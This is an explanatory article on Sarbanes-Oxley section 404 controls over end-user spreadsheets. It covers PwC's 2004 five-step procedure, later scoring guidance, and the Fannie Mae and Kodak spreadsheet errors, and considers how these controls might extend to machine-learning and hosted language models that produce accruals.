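# Sarbanes-Oxley controls over spreadsheets as a precedent for AI models in financial reporting

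## What section 404 requires and how a spreadsheet or a model enters a filing

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 requires public companies to assess each year the controls that should keep serious errors out of their financial statements. Larger companies made their first assessments for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004. They soon had to deal with end-user computing (EUC), which means the spreadsheets, small databases and scripts that business staff build and run outside the IT department. In July 2004, the accounting firm PwC published a five-step procedure for controlling spreadsheets.

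Companies now use AI models to produce some of the same figures they calculate in spreadsheets. It is unclear how far the controls for spreadsheets can apply to these models, because a model can change when someone retrains or updates it, may give different answers to the same question, and has no formulas for a reviewer to check one by one. Section 404 mentions neither spreadsheets nor AI, and the company is responsible for the reliability of a figure whatever tool produced it.

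### The duties in sections 302 and 404

Section 404(a) requires each annual report to state that management is responsible for internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), and to give management's assessment of whether ICFR was effective on the last day of the fiscal year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, defined ICFR. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of public companies, adopted the definition almost word for word in its first standard on the subject, printed in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004). ICFR is a process that the chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise, and that the board, management and staff carry out, to give reasonable assurance that financial reporting is reliable and follows accepted accounting principles. It includes keeping accurate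 records, making sure that transactions are authorised, and catching any material unauthorised use of assets. Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because people make mistakes and can collude or override a control.

Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the financial statements to also attest to management's assessment. In practice, the firm tests the controls and publishes an opinion on them. The auditor's procedures do not count as part of the company's ICFR, so a company whose staff never review a spreadsheet cannot argue that the auditors would have caught a mistake in it.

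Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification with every quarterly report as well as the annual one. They certify, among other things, that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious faults in the controls. The certification is the same whether a figure comes from a model or a ledger.

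Faults in controls come in three grades. A control deficiency exists when a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The deficiency may be in design (a necessary control is missing, or would fail even if everyone followed it) or in operation (people skip the control, or lack the authority or skill to perform it). A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The 2004 standard used the phrase "more than remote" likelihood, and regulators adopted the present wording in 2007. If even one material weakness exists at year-end, management must report that ICFR was ineffective.

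The severity of a control deficiency depends on what could have gone wrong. A company whose spreadsheet has given the right answer every quarter may still have a material weakness if anyone in the department could have altered the spreadsheet and nobody would have noticed a large error.

Disclosure controls are broader than ICFR, which covers only the financial statements and their notes. They apply to everything a company must report to the SEC, and the company's officers evaluate them every quarter. Georgiev (2026) gives the example of Reddit's average of 121 million daily active users in the fourth quarter of 2025. Investors care about such a number, but it does not appear on the income statement or balance sheet. If a company used a model to remove automated accounts from its user count, the controls over that model would be disclosure controls, and the auditor's attestation would not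 cover them.

Management must evaluate its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) against a recognised framework that a body of experts developed with public comment. Most US companies use the one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. The current version, from 2013, has 17 principles grouped under five components (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring). Management can call ICFR effective only if the components and the relevant principles are present, functioning and working together. Principle 11 covers general controls over technology, and principle 13 covers the quality of the information that other controls depend on, so both are directly relevant to spreadsheets and models. COSO added guidance on AI in 2026.

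### Manual and automated controls

A manual control is something a person does, such as a controller comparing this quarter's accrual with last quarter's, asking about any large change, and signing off. An automated control is something a program does, such as blocking a payment when the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record disagree. Many controls mix the two. The controller's comparison, for example, relies on a report from the accounting system, and if that report leaves out a subsidiary, reviewing it carefully will not help much.

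Auditors test a manual control on a sample of occasions because people get tired and skip steps. A conventional program works the same way each time, so one or a few tests can cover the whole year if the company ran the same program all year. General IT controls are meant to ensure that it did. They govern who can access programs and data, how staff test and approve changes, and how the programs run from day to day. If a developer could have changed the payment-matching rule in August without leaving a record, a successful test in March shows only that the rule worked in March. Auditors have a rule that lets them rely on earlier tests when a program has not changed, but it is hard to apply to models that are retrained.

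Spreadsheets already fit this scheme badly. A workbook is a program because it turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules. But it usually sits in a shared folder, where the person entering data can also change the formulas, and the general IT controls on the company's main ledger do not cover it.

### One accrual, calculated three ways

A hypothetical manufacturer's quarter ends on 31 March. Contractors maintain its plants, and some have not yet billed for work they have done. Accounting rules require the company to record the expense in the quarter when the work took place, so the finance team has to estimate the unbilled amount. This estimate, called an accrual, increases expenses on the income statement and liabilities on the balance sheet. Suppose the maintenance orders total $12 million, plant managers report that the work is 80% complete, and the contractors have billed $7.4 million.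 The completed work is worth $9.6 million, so the accrual should be $2.2 million.

Much of the route to the filing is the same whatever tool makes the estimate. The source data come from the purchasing system, the plants and the ledger of invoices. After the estimate is made, one person prepares a journal entry and another approves it. The entry goes into the general ledger, consolidation software adds up the subsidiaries, and the total ends up in the quarterly report, Form 10-Q. With or without AI, a plant manager can overstate progress and a clerk can post the entry twice. In the filing, the $2.2 million is a small part of a much larger line, and no outside reader could detect an error in it.

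An accountant exports the orders and invoices into a spreadsheet and types in the completion percentages, and the formulas calculate the total. The export may omit orders that the plants opened in the last week of March. A total may stop at row 200 when the list now runs to row 230. Someone may have typed a number over a formula last quarter to force a correction and never restored the formula. If the 30 missing rows hold $600,000 of unbilled work, the company books $1.6 million and overstates its pre-tax profit by $600,000. A second person has to open the spreadsheet to find this error, but can find it there because the formula is readable and the same inputs give the same wrong total every time.

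If the company uses a machine-learning model, it fits the model to several years of past invoices. For each open order, the model uses facts such as the contractor, the type of work, the order's value and the days since work began to predict how much the contractor has still to bill for work up to 31 March. The accrual is the sum of these predictions. The past data matter as much as the current data. If clerks used to code some maintenance invoices as equipment purchases, the model's predictions will omit similar costs. If contractors raised their rates in February, the predictions will still reflect the old rates and the accrual will be too low, which is an example of drift. A data scientist can retrain the model in March to correct this, but retraining may change every prediction, including those that were already accurate.

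A reviewer who opens this model finds a large set of fitted numbers and no formula that multiplies orders by completion and subtracts bills. The company can still check the model by comparing its predictions with the real invoices, which arrive in April and May. Accruals suit this kind of outcome testing unusually well because the actual amounts are known within weeks. But larger companies must file Form 10-Q within 40 days of the quarter's end, so some of the invoices arrive after the filing.

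**With a hosted language model.** In the third version, an accountant sends the contracts, the orders and the contractors' emails to a language model run by an outside vendor, with an instruction to list and total all work done by 31 March and not yet billed. The model can use material that is never entered in a database, such as an email mentioning that a job finished early. It may also treat a price ceiling as the price, or include an amount that appears in none of the documents. Two runs on the same files may give $2.2 million and $2.0 million, and the accountant has to choose between them. The wording of the instruction is part of the calculation, so even a colleague's minor rewording changes the method. The vendor may also update the model between quarters, and the company's change control (requesting, testing and approving each change before use, and recording every step) does not extend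 to the vendor.

The accountant can trace each listed amount back to its contract. This is a control over the listed items, but it cannot reveal a contract that the model left out. Omissions are usually the bigger worry with liabilities, since a missing liability makes profit look better. The model's explanation of the total does not settle the matter either, because it is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the number.

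All three versions fall within ICFR, and management needs some control that would catch a material error in any of them. What counts as material depends on the company. A $600,000 error hardly matters to a group that earns billions but could matter a great deal to one that earns $5 million.

### Who needs an auditor's attestation

Nearly every company that files annual reports with the SEC must include the management assessment; registered investment companies and issuers of asset-backed securities are among the exceptions. Fewer companies need the auditor's attestation, which depends mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A company with a float of $75 million or more generally needs an attestation, unless its annual revenue is below $100 million and its float is below $700 million. Emerging growth companies are also exempt. A company can keep that status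 for about five years after its initial public offering, as long as its revenue stays under $1.235 billion and its float does not put it in the top category of filers, which now starts at $700 million.

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to shrink this group. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would require an attestation only from companies in the top category, the "large accelerated filers". The threshold for that category would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of float, and a company would have to meet it two years running and have five years of reporting history. The SEC estimated that 1,596 companies would become newly exempt, about 60% of those that need an attestation now. Georgiev puts the share at 58%, which fits the SEC's count of 1,146 companies that would stay in the top category. Those 1,146 account for about 93.5%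 of all public float.

The case for the change is mostly about cost. Companies do not disclose what they pay for attestation alone, so the estimates are rough. In 2019 the SEC estimated the cost at $210,000 per company per year. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 98 companies that had lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year they lost it, though attestation probably accounted for only part of the rise. The companies in line for the new exemption are larger, so they probably pay more in dollars but less relative to their size. The SEC hopes that cheaper compliance will bring companies to the public markets and keep them there; the number filing on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce have made the same argument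 for years, according to *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* (Ho, 2026).

Opponents dispute this explanation for the shortage of IPOs. Ho quotes Benjamin Schiffrin of the advocacy group Better Markets, who blames the ease of raising money privately. Georgiev doubts that Congress authorized the SEC to grant so large an exemption, and he objects to the companies it would cover. GE Vernova, an energy business that split off from General Electric, has a float of $144 billion and already obtains an attestation, but it would no longer need one because it has not yet reported on its own for five years. Few companies are in that position. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, cite the SEC's estimate that 20.7% of companies would be large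 accelerated filers without the five-year wait, compared with 19.2% with it, a difference of roughly 90 companies.

Evidence on whether auditor attestation improves controls is mixed. In recent years about 5% of large accelerated filers reported a material weakness at year-end, against about 16% of the middle category and 42% of the smallest, which are exempt from attestation. These rates do not isolate the auditor's effect, because the exempt companies also tend to be younger and to have fewer accounting staff. The 2020 rule change that exempted low-revenue companies allows a cleaner comparison, and one study cited by the SEC found no significant decline afterwards in the quality of controls or financial reporting. However, a 2011 SEC staff study found that auditors' testing generally brought out deficiencies that management had not disclosed. The study of the 2020 change covers companies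 with less than $100 million in revenue, so it is weak evidence for exempting a company with $38 billion, as GE Vernova had in 2025. The SEC responds that analysts and institutional investors watch larger companies more closely.

The Center for Audit Quality argues in *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) that confidence in controls matters more as companies use AI in financial reporting. The Center, which represents audit firms, favours simpler categories but thinks the exemptions may be too broad. Its members earn the fees at stake, but a finance department that cannot read a model's logic has more use for a second opinion than a department checking spreadsheet formulas.

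The comment period closed on 20 July 2026. In a later client memo, *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*, the law firm Cahill wrote that the SEC had not issued final rules and that the firm expected prompt adoption. As far as public accounts show, the proposal was still pending in early December 2026.

Adoption would not change management's duty under section 404(a) or the officers' certifications. A newly exempt company that used a model for its accruals would still have to assess its controls over that model every year. Its auditor would still have to understand the controls relevant to the audit of the financial statements, and report in writing to management and the audit committee any significant deficiency or material weakness it identified. But the auditor would not have to test the company's controls as a whole and publish an opinion on whether they were effective.

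## The 2004 PwC procedure for controlling spreadsheets

### How section 404 came to cover spreadsheets

The SEC's June 2003 rules for Section 404 pointed companies to the COSO framework. The version then in use dated from 1992 and was little help with spreadsheets. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who studies spreadsheet errors, reviewed it for *Spreadsheets and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2006) and found two short paragraphs on end-user computing and no mention of spreadsheets. COSO advised setting company-wide policies for such tools and controlling them much as a company would control a mainframe.

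In March 2004 the PCAOB approved a new audit standard, *Auditing Standard No. 2*, because it had decided that the existing one was insufficient for section 404. Auditors now had to understand how a company initiates, authorises, records, processes and reports its transactions. They also had to consider controls over program development, program changes, computer operations, and access to programs and data. If a company uses a spreadsheet to produce a reported figure, the spreadsheet therefore falls under section 404, and the auditor has to ask who can alter it.

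Most companies used spreadsheets somewhere in their financial reporting. In a 2004 survey, one of several from the period that Panko collected, 85% of 118 US business leaders said their companies used spreadsheets in financial reporting and forecasting. During a 2005 webcast, Panko asked roughly 800 finance professionals whether their firms had spreadsheets "of material importance" in financial reporting, and about 88% said they did.

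*IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* listed controls for spreadsheets in April 2004, three months before PwC's paper. Its publisher, the IT Governance Institute, was a research body linked to the main association of IT auditors. The Institute said that staff should document their spreadsheets, back them up, restrict access to them, and regularly review whether they sort, summarise and report accurately. Someone independent should verify the inputs, processing and outputs. The Institute also suggested tests, such as watching a user try to open a file without authority. PwC's six-page paper offered a way to decide which of several hundred spreadsheets deserved this effort, which the Institute had not yet done. Panko searched the web for advice on controlling spreadsheets under the Act and found almost nothing else, since nearly every result was about using spreadsheets to document compliance.

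None of this guidance had the force of law, and the IT Governance Institute printed a notice that neither the SEC nor the PCAOB had endorsed its work. The PCAOB's staff explicitly addressed spreadsheets in the *Staff Views* of January 2009, written for auditors of smaller companies. The *Staff Views* suggested that auditors might test spreadsheet formulas, access, back-ups, and the completeness and accuracy of what the spreadsheets report. By then, larger companies had been through several annual assessments.

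People inside companies could easily mistake advice for law. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Spreadsheet Controls Memo*, a template from the compliance publisher KnowledgeLeader, wrongly tells finance staff that the Act itself requires companies to document controls over spreadsheets. A company can ignore half of PwC's list without breaking any rule, but it may have a material weakness if its controls would let a large error through.

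### PwC's five steps

PwC's *The Use of Spreadsheets*, published in July 2004, cites costly spreadsheet errors at other companies as a reason to act. Its procedure starts with an inventory of every spreadsheet that supports a significant part of financial reporting. For each one, the company records the spreadsheet's name, what it does, which financial amounts it calculates, the department that developed it (the "owner"), the other departments that use it, and how often and how extensively people change it. The later steps depend on this inventory because a company cannot set controls for a spreadsheet it does not know about.

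Next, the company classifies each spreadsheet by use and by complexity. Operational spreadsheets, such as a list of unpaid invoices, track work. Analytical spreadsheets help managers judge whether a figure looks reasonable. Financial spreadsheets directly determine amounts in the general ledger or the financial statements. Complexity is low if the spreadsheet is only a log, moderate if it does simple arithmetic such as totals and products, and high if it contains a model, macros (small programs stored in the workbook) or links between many sheets. The company rates the two separately because use shows how far an error would spread, while complexity is meant to show how likely an error is.

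Panko doubts the second part, because research on spreadsheets and software suggests that length predicts the number of errors better than complexity does. PwC put complexity at the top of its list of risk factors and size halfway down. Panko puts the error rate at about 2% of formula cells without thorough testing, and notes that difficult programs have at most about four times the error rate of simple ones. At those rates, a workbook with 2,000 simple formulas would contain about 40 errors and one with 200 complex formulas at most about 16, yet a company that followed PwC's ratings would probably check the complex one more closely.

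In the third step the company decides which controls each important spreadsheet needs. PwC named twelve.

| Control | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Change control | Requests and tests each change, and has a second person sign it off |
| Version control | Uses names, dates and folders so that staff open only the current, approved version |
| Access control | Limits the file to people who need it, with a password |
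| Input control | Reconciles typed or imported data with the source |
| Security and integrity of data | Keeps the file in a protected folder and locks the formula cells |
| Documentation | Writes down the purpose and workings, and keeps the description current |
| Development life cycle | Builds the workbook in the usual stages of a software project, including testing |
| Back-ups | Copies the file regularly so that staff can restore it |
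| Archiving | Keeps old versions in read-only form for later review |
| Logic inspection | Has someone other than the developer check the formulas |
| Segregation of duties | Defines who owns the file, who may change it and who signs it off |
| Overall analytics | Builds in ratios and cross-checks that expose errors or fraud |

How many of the twelve controls a spreadsheet needs depends on its use, its complexity and how reliable its output has to be. Version control, access control, input control and back-ups matter as much for a simple list of unpaid invoices as for a valuation model. The list has hardly any logic to inspect, but staff can still open last quarter's copy by mistake, mistype an amount or delete a row.

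In the fourth step, a gap assessment, the company compares its existing controls with the ones it has decided it needs, and checks that the existing ones work. PwC suggested, for example, that a reviewer test a sample of cells to see whether they are locked, or compare the date in a file's name with the date the operating system last recorded a change. If the file name ends in 31 March and the system shows a change on 9 April, somebody has edited the approved version.

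Last comes remediation. The company assigns each gap to a particular person, ranks the gaps and sets deadlines.

Testing is the weak part of the procedure. PwC called it critical but did not explain how to do it or how it differs from logic inspection. Panko explains that a tester feeds different values into a workbook and checks the results, while an inspector reads it cell by cell. He also objects that PwC asked for only one independent inspector, although software developers have long known that one inspector misses many errors. He cites a study of 84 software projects in which testing took 27% to 34% of the time, depending on how difficult the program was. Finance departments tested far less. In the 2005 webcast poll, 24% of respondents said their firm tested almost none of its material spreadsheets, and 16% said it tested nearly all. Only 12% said their firm's tests covered every cell,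 and 2% said it did so with more than one tester.

### Why PwC treated spreadsheets as manual

PwC treated a spreadsheet as a manual process rather than an automated control that could be tested once a year, even though a workbook calculates by itself. General IT controls do not protect a file in a shared folder, so the company has to either check the workbook each time it uses it, as it would check an accountant's hand calculation, or protect the file well enough to show that nothing has changed.

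For the most complex spreadsheets, PwC instead advised moving the calculation into a formal IT system. There, developers work in a separate environment from users, changes go through the IT department's approval process, and the system records who did what. The calculation becomes an ordinary automated control. The advice is sound where a company uses the same complicated model every quarter and rarely needs to change it.

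Finance staff also had most reason to resist this advice, because they use spreadsheets so that they can make changes quickly. *Beyond Regulatory Compliance for Spreadsheet Controls* (Leon, Abraham and Kalbers, 2010) cites surveys on "spreadmarts", the private stores of company data that analysts keep in spreadsheets. About 80% of IT professionals wanted to eliminate them, but 60% to 80% of the analysts and managers concerned thought them a good solution. Executive orders to get rid of them usually failed. A company that forces a workbook into an IT system may later find that someone exports the system's output to a new workbook to make adjustments. If that workbook is missing from the inventory, the company has less control than before.

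### Scoring and ownership in later guidance

By 2006, after two years of assessments, companies were complaining about the cost. The SEC and the PCAOB responded by moving from what Leon and colleagues call a "checklist" approach to one that starts from the financial statements and works down to the controls that matter most. Under this approach, some spreadsheets need more attention than others, and some need none. The second edition of the IT Governance Institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2006) introduced a score based on this idea.

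A company rates each spreadsheet from 1 to 3 for impact and from 1 to 3 for likelihood of error, then multiplies the two ratings. Impact depends on the spreadsheet's purpose and on the dollar value it handles relative to materiality, the size of error that would matter to investors. Impact is high if the spreadsheet handles more than half of materiality or posts to the general ledger. Likelihood depends on complexity, the number of users and how often the file changes. The company takes no action for a score of 1 to 3. For a score of 4 to 6, it applies access control, change control and documentation. For a score of 7 to 9, it also applies formal testing, input control, protection of formulas and logic inspection.

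This is easier to apply than PwC's ratings, but multiplying the scores gives some odd results. The only possible products of two whole numbers from 1 to 3 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, so a spreadsheet gets a logic inspection only if it has the top rating on both scales. A simple workbook that posts a large entry to the ledger, rarely changes and has a single user would score 3 for impact and 1 for likelihood. The guideline for a product of 3 is to leave the workbook alone, even though nobody but its user looks at it. PwC would at least have marked it as financial. The Institute did tell companies to use judgement and adapt the method, and a sensible company would overrule the score here.

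Rules on ownership developed more slowly. PwC's inventory names a department for each spreadsheet. Its control on segregation of duties tells the company to define roles for ownership and sign-off, but the entry is so brief that Panko thought it gave little guidance. If only a department is named, there may be nobody who can explain a formula after its staff change. By 2006, the IT Governance Institute had seen the resulting confusion over who was responsible for significant spreadsheets. It listed this among the lessons of the first two years and recommended formal agreement on responsibility. Yet its own inventory has no field for an owner. The five fields are the spreadsheet's name, the business process, the lines of the financial statements it affects, a description and the dollar value.

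In June 2010 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside companies, published a 32-page guide, *Global Technology Audit Guide (GTAG) 14: Auditing User-developed Applications*. User-developed applications include spreadsheets, databases and reports that staff build for themselves. In its description of the guide, the IIA explains that staff who are free to work on data without the IT department also inherit the risks that the department used to control: the data may be wrong, unavailable when needed, or seen by people who should not see them.

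Under the guide, management is responsible for the inventory, but the internal auditors draw up their own list and compare the two. They then check how management identifies the applications and their owners, who changes the applications and how, and which systems they feed. According to the magazine CFO, the IIA advised auditors to start with the files used in the financial close if no inventory exists, and to give special attention to those that support manual journal entries. Treasury & Risk reported that the IIA wanted these audits done every year and any problem treated as a control weakness.

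The second list is probably the guide's most useful addition, because it tests the inventory with which PwC's procedure begins. Mary Ann Tourney, internal audit manager at the drug maker Talecris Biotherapeutics, told CFO that the main difficulty was finding all the relevant files, which she called "sort of a scavenger hunt". A spreadsheet on someone's hard drive can feed the ledger for years without appearing in any inventory. The auditors' position is somewhat awkward, since the IIA also encouraged them to help management design its controls. The IT Governance Institute had already warned in 2006 that auditors who design a control should not test it.

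### A formula change in a warranty workbook

A hypothetical pump maker repairs faulty products free of charge for two years. It has to record the expected cost of repairs when it sells the pumps, and it keeps a reserve for them as a liability on the balance sheet. A workbook calculates the reserve each quarter. For each of three product lines, it multiplies the number of pumps still under warranty by the share the company expects to repair and by the average cost of a repair over the past 12 months. A macro imports the repair records from the service department's database. At the end of March the reserve is $3.0 million, or $1.0 million for each line.

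The inventory entry lists the workbook's name (Warranty reserve, version 3.1), description and amount. It also lists financial accounting as the owning department and the service department as another user. The company adds a named owner, the assistant controller, who is responsible for the workbook's purpose, risks and controls. Staff enter new data every quarter and change the formulas about twice a year.

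Under PwC's scheme the workbook is financial, because its result goes into the ledger, and highly complex, because of the macro and the linked sheets. The company should therefore consider all twelve controls, and eventually a formal IT system. The IT Governance Institute's score is less clear. If materiality is $5 million, the reserve is 60% of it and the impact rating is 3. For likelihood, the macro rates high, but four users and occasional changes both rate moderate, so the company could reasonably choose 3 or 2. A likelihood of 3 gives a score of 9, for which the guideline includes all seven of the Institute's controls, but a likelihood of 2 gives a score of 6, for which it omits formal testing and logic inspection.

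In June a warranty analyst notices that parts have become more expensive. Repairs over the past three months have cost 10% more than the 12-month average in every product line, so the reserve is too low. The analyst asks to change the formula to a three-month average and writes down the reason. The assistant controller agrees that the new method is better accounting and approves the work. The analyst then makes the change in a copy, while version 3.1 stays in use.

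A colleague from cost accounting, who had no part in building the workbook, tests the copy. She runs the March data through the old version and gets $3.0 million, as before. With repair costs set 10% higher for the latest three months and everything else unchanged, the new version should give $3.3 million, but it gives $3.18 million. Two product lines have risen to $1.1 million each, but the third has fallen to $980,000.

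She opens the third sheet and finds that the formula averages the three oldest months in the table instead of the three latest, because the service department sorts that table in the opposite order. Repairs in those oldest months were 2% cheaper than the average. Without the test, the company would have understated the reserve by $120,000. A reviewer who looked only at the total would have had no reason to suspect an error, because everyone expected the reserve to rise and it had risen by 6%.

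The analyst corrects the formula. The colleague repeats the test, which now gives $3.3 million, and reads the changed formulas on all three sheets. She does not know the macro's programming language, so someone from the IT department checks that it still imports every repair record. The assistant controller reviews the results and signs off. The analyst enters the request, the test, the error and the approval on a log sheet in the workbook, locks the formula cells and saves the file as version 3.2 in the restricted folder. Version 3.1 goes into a read-only archive.

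PwC suggested a stricter check for changes like this one, in which two people independently make the change in separate copies and then compare the copies. This check would also have exposed the wrong rows, unless both people had misread the table in the same way.

### What the method assumes

Almost every step in that example depends on the file staying the same until someone edits it. Change control begins with a request, so it governs only changes that someone in the company decides to make, and the label "version 3.2" is useful only if the file with that name is the same in September as it was in June. Spreadsheets do not meet this condition perfectly, because a workbook linked to another file can take in new values when that file changes, and a software update can alter how a function behaves. But saved formulas generally stay the same, and anyone who changes them leaves a new date on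 the file, whereas a vendor can update a hosted model without leaving such a trace.

The method also needs formulas that a second person can read. The colleague from cost accounting could see which rows the faulty formula covered, explain why they were wrong and work out the effect in dollars, so she could be confident that the correction had fixed the cause. Many accountants cannot read macros, but the company can usually find someone who can. There may be nobody who can read the fitted numbers of a machine-learning model in the same way.

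Finally, the same input has to give the same output. The old version returned exactly $3.0 million on the March data, so the colleague could attribute any other difference to the new formula. If the unchanged workbook had returned $3.0 million on one run and $2.9 million on the next, a shortfall of $120,000 would have looked like ordinary variation, and she might never have opened the third sheet. Some workbooks draw random numbers, for instance to simulate future prices, but staff can save those numbers and repeat the calculation exactly.

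PwC had little reason to state these assumptions in 2004, because nearly every spreadsheet met them. Some of the twelve controls depend on them more than others. Logic inspection is impossible without readable formulas, and a before-and-after test is hard to interpret without repeatable output. But reconciling the imported repair records with the service database works the same way however the records are processed afterwards, and so does the rule that analysts cannot approve their own changes to the method.

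## Fannie Mae, Kodak and the record of spreadsheet weaknesses

Nine months before PwC published its procedure, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had to correct its quarterly results because of a spreadsheet mistake. Kodak made a different kind of spreadsheet error in 2005, after large companies had completed their first section 404 assessments. PwC's twelve controls would have worked very differently on the two mistakes. It is harder to tell whether section 404 made such mistakes rarer, because most of the evidence comes from companies' own disclosures.

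### Fannie Mae's correction of October 2003

Fannie Mae, a shareholder-owned company with a government charter, bought mortgages, packaged them into securities and sold these to investors. In the third quarter of 2003 it adopted FAS 149, an amendment to the accounting rules for derivatives and hedging. Its *Third Quarter Earnings* (2003), released on 16 October, included an after-tax gain of $185.1 million from the change. The company had not fully automated its process for the new standard, and staff did part of the work in a spreadsheet. On 29 October it issued a corrected release. In *$1.2 Billion Fannie Error Helps Case for More Oversight*, Crowley (2003) quotes Jayne Shontell, the company's head of investor relations, who blamed "honest mistakes" in that spreadsheet.

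Both versions of the figures appear in Fannie Mae's *Form 8-K/A* (2003), which the company sent to the SEC the next day.

| At 30 September 2003, in $ millions | Released 16 October | Released 29 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net rise in value of securities still held (unrealised gains) | 2,136 | 3,415 | +1,279 |
| Results of cash flow hedges | −2,408 | −2,551 | −143 |
| Stockholders' equity | 16,388 | 17,524 | +1,136 |
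| Total assets | 1,018,135 | 1,019,171 | +1,036 |
| Core capital above the legal minimum (estimate) | 1,351 | 1,316 | −35 |

Fannie Mae recorded unrealised gains and the results of certain hedges directly in equity, so the correction did not change its net income. Some news reports wrongly called the mistake an earnings error. They also disagreed about its size, partly because some cited the rise in equity, about $1.1 billion, and others the rise in unrealised gains, nearly $1.3 billion. The correction increased equity but slightly worsened the company's regulatory capital position, probably because the legal minimum rises with total assets while the capital that counts towards it excludes unrealised gains.

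The first release had understated unrealised gains by 37% and equity by about 6.5%, but total assets by only 0.1%, so anyone checking whether the balance sheet total looked reasonable would have seen nothing wrong. Pryor writes in *Fannie Mae $1.2bn honest mistake* that the company apparently found the error during routine preparation of the statements for filing. If so, a later check worked, but investors had already had the wrong figures for about two weeks. Company officials cited in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Accounting Error Snags Fannie Mae* (2003) said the correction was also announced early and without authorisation. The shares fell sharply before steadying later that day.

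The company's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), gave a fuller explanation when it wrote to Fannie Mae on 24 February 2004. An employee had changed a formula in an Excel spreadsheet without approval, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO IDs 70 Flawed Accting Systems at GSE*. OFHEO had also learned that Fannie Mae relied on more than 70 end-user systems in its financial reporting. Inman (2004) lists the other flaws OFHEO found in these systems: missing technical and user documentation, too little testing, and inadequate backup and recovery. In July 2003, the chief executive, Franklin Raines, had told reporters that the company had automated its accounting systems and could correct a mistake quickly.

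OFHEO gave the company 30 days to submit a plan. Accounting Today's *OFHEO to Fannie Mae* (2004) reported that the plan had to include a schedule for fully automating the FAS 149 accounting. Fannie Mae also had to plan to automate every other end-user system in financial reporting, or explain why it should not. PwC was more tolerant that July, advising automation only for the most complex spreadsheets.

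Of PwC's twelve controls, change control is the most relevant to this failure. A second person testing the new formula could have run the same data through the old one and asked why the results differed by more than a billion dollars. Approval without a test might not have helped, since a manager can approve a wrong formula. Locked cells would at least have made a casual change difficult. Logic inspection would probably also have exposed the mistake, but only if it took place after the employee changed the formula.

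A comparison with earlier quarters, the simplest form of overall analytics, would have been less useful than usual because the accounting standard was new. Panko writes that even a large error may not be obvious when a spreadsheet models a new situation, since nobody knows what the answer should look like. An independent estimate of the unrealised gains from market prices would have been more likely to reveal the error.

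National Mortgage News' *Street OK with Fannie Snafu for Now* reported that Matt Vetto, an analyst at Smith Barney, thought it unlikely that anyone would discover more errors, but OFHEO's examination later found that Fannie Mae's senior managers had used improper accounting for years to keep earnings growth steady. Spreadsheet controls would have done little to stop this, because the people responsible for enforcing them were also choosing the accounting.

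### The two errors in PwC's paper

PwC's 2004 paper briefly describes errors at two companies without naming them. At the first, a financial institution, someone changed a formula without approval, causing a $1 billion misclassification of securities. The size and cause resemble Fannie Mae's error, but Fannie Mae's filing shows a change in the value of its gains and does not mention a misclassification. This evidence does not establish whether the two are the same case or separate ones.

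The other company, a utility, lost $24 million when a copy-and-paste mistake in a spreadsheet led it to bid more than it intended for hedging contracts. Pryor mentions a loss of the same size at TransAlta, a Canadian power company, in June 2003, which is probably the same event. Input control would have caught the mistake if a second person had compared the bids with the source figures before the utility submitted them.

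The utility really did lose this money, so the loss was not a reporting error, and accurate accounts would show it. A spreadsheet used only to prepare bids would fall outside ICFR, so a company could have passed its section 404 assessment and still made this mistake.

### Kodak's severance accrual

In November 2005 Kodak restated its third-quarter results. Press reports at the time described an $11 million spreadsheet error, in which staff had entered too many zeros in one employee's severance. Kodak accrued the amount but never paid it. Robert Brust, the company's chief financial officer, called the failure a material weakness in the controls over accounting for restructuring.

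Two extra zeros would turn $110,000 into $11 million. The total would be wrong even if every formula in the workbook were correct, so a reviewer could have checked the logic cell by cell and found nothing. Change control would not have helped either, because entering a new amount is ordinary use of the spreadsheet. Kodak was cutting thousands of jobs, so an extra $11 million would not necessarily have stood out in the total.

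Input control would have caught the error if someone had compared the typed amount with the employee's severance agreement. So would a simple form of overall analytics, such as a warning for any individual amount above $1 million. Both checks take little effort, and neither depends on how the company calculates the total, so they would work just as well if a machine-learning model or a language model had produced the accrual, as long as it listed an amount for each employee.

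### Early disclosures and counts

Many smaller companies also reported trouble with spreadsheets in 2005. The trade publication Compliance Week reviewed disclosures from that spring and summer. Some admitted poor controls without reporting an error. Sonic Solutions and Modtech Holdings said in nearly identical words that they lacked adequate controls over spreadsheets used in financial reporting. Shurgard Storage Centers consolidated its accounts mainly in ordinary spreadsheet software and called this a material weakness.

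Four companies reported actual mistakes. A wrong formula led Foamex to misstate its inventories, and a computational error led CPAC, the owner of the Fuller Brush Company, to do the same. Edge Petroleum overstated its property because a spreadsheet meant to cancel out balances between subsidiaries missed some amounts. Rentrak, which supplied videos to rental shops, overstated its cost of sales because of wrong data in a spreadsheet. Its auditor found the error, which the company's own checks had missed.

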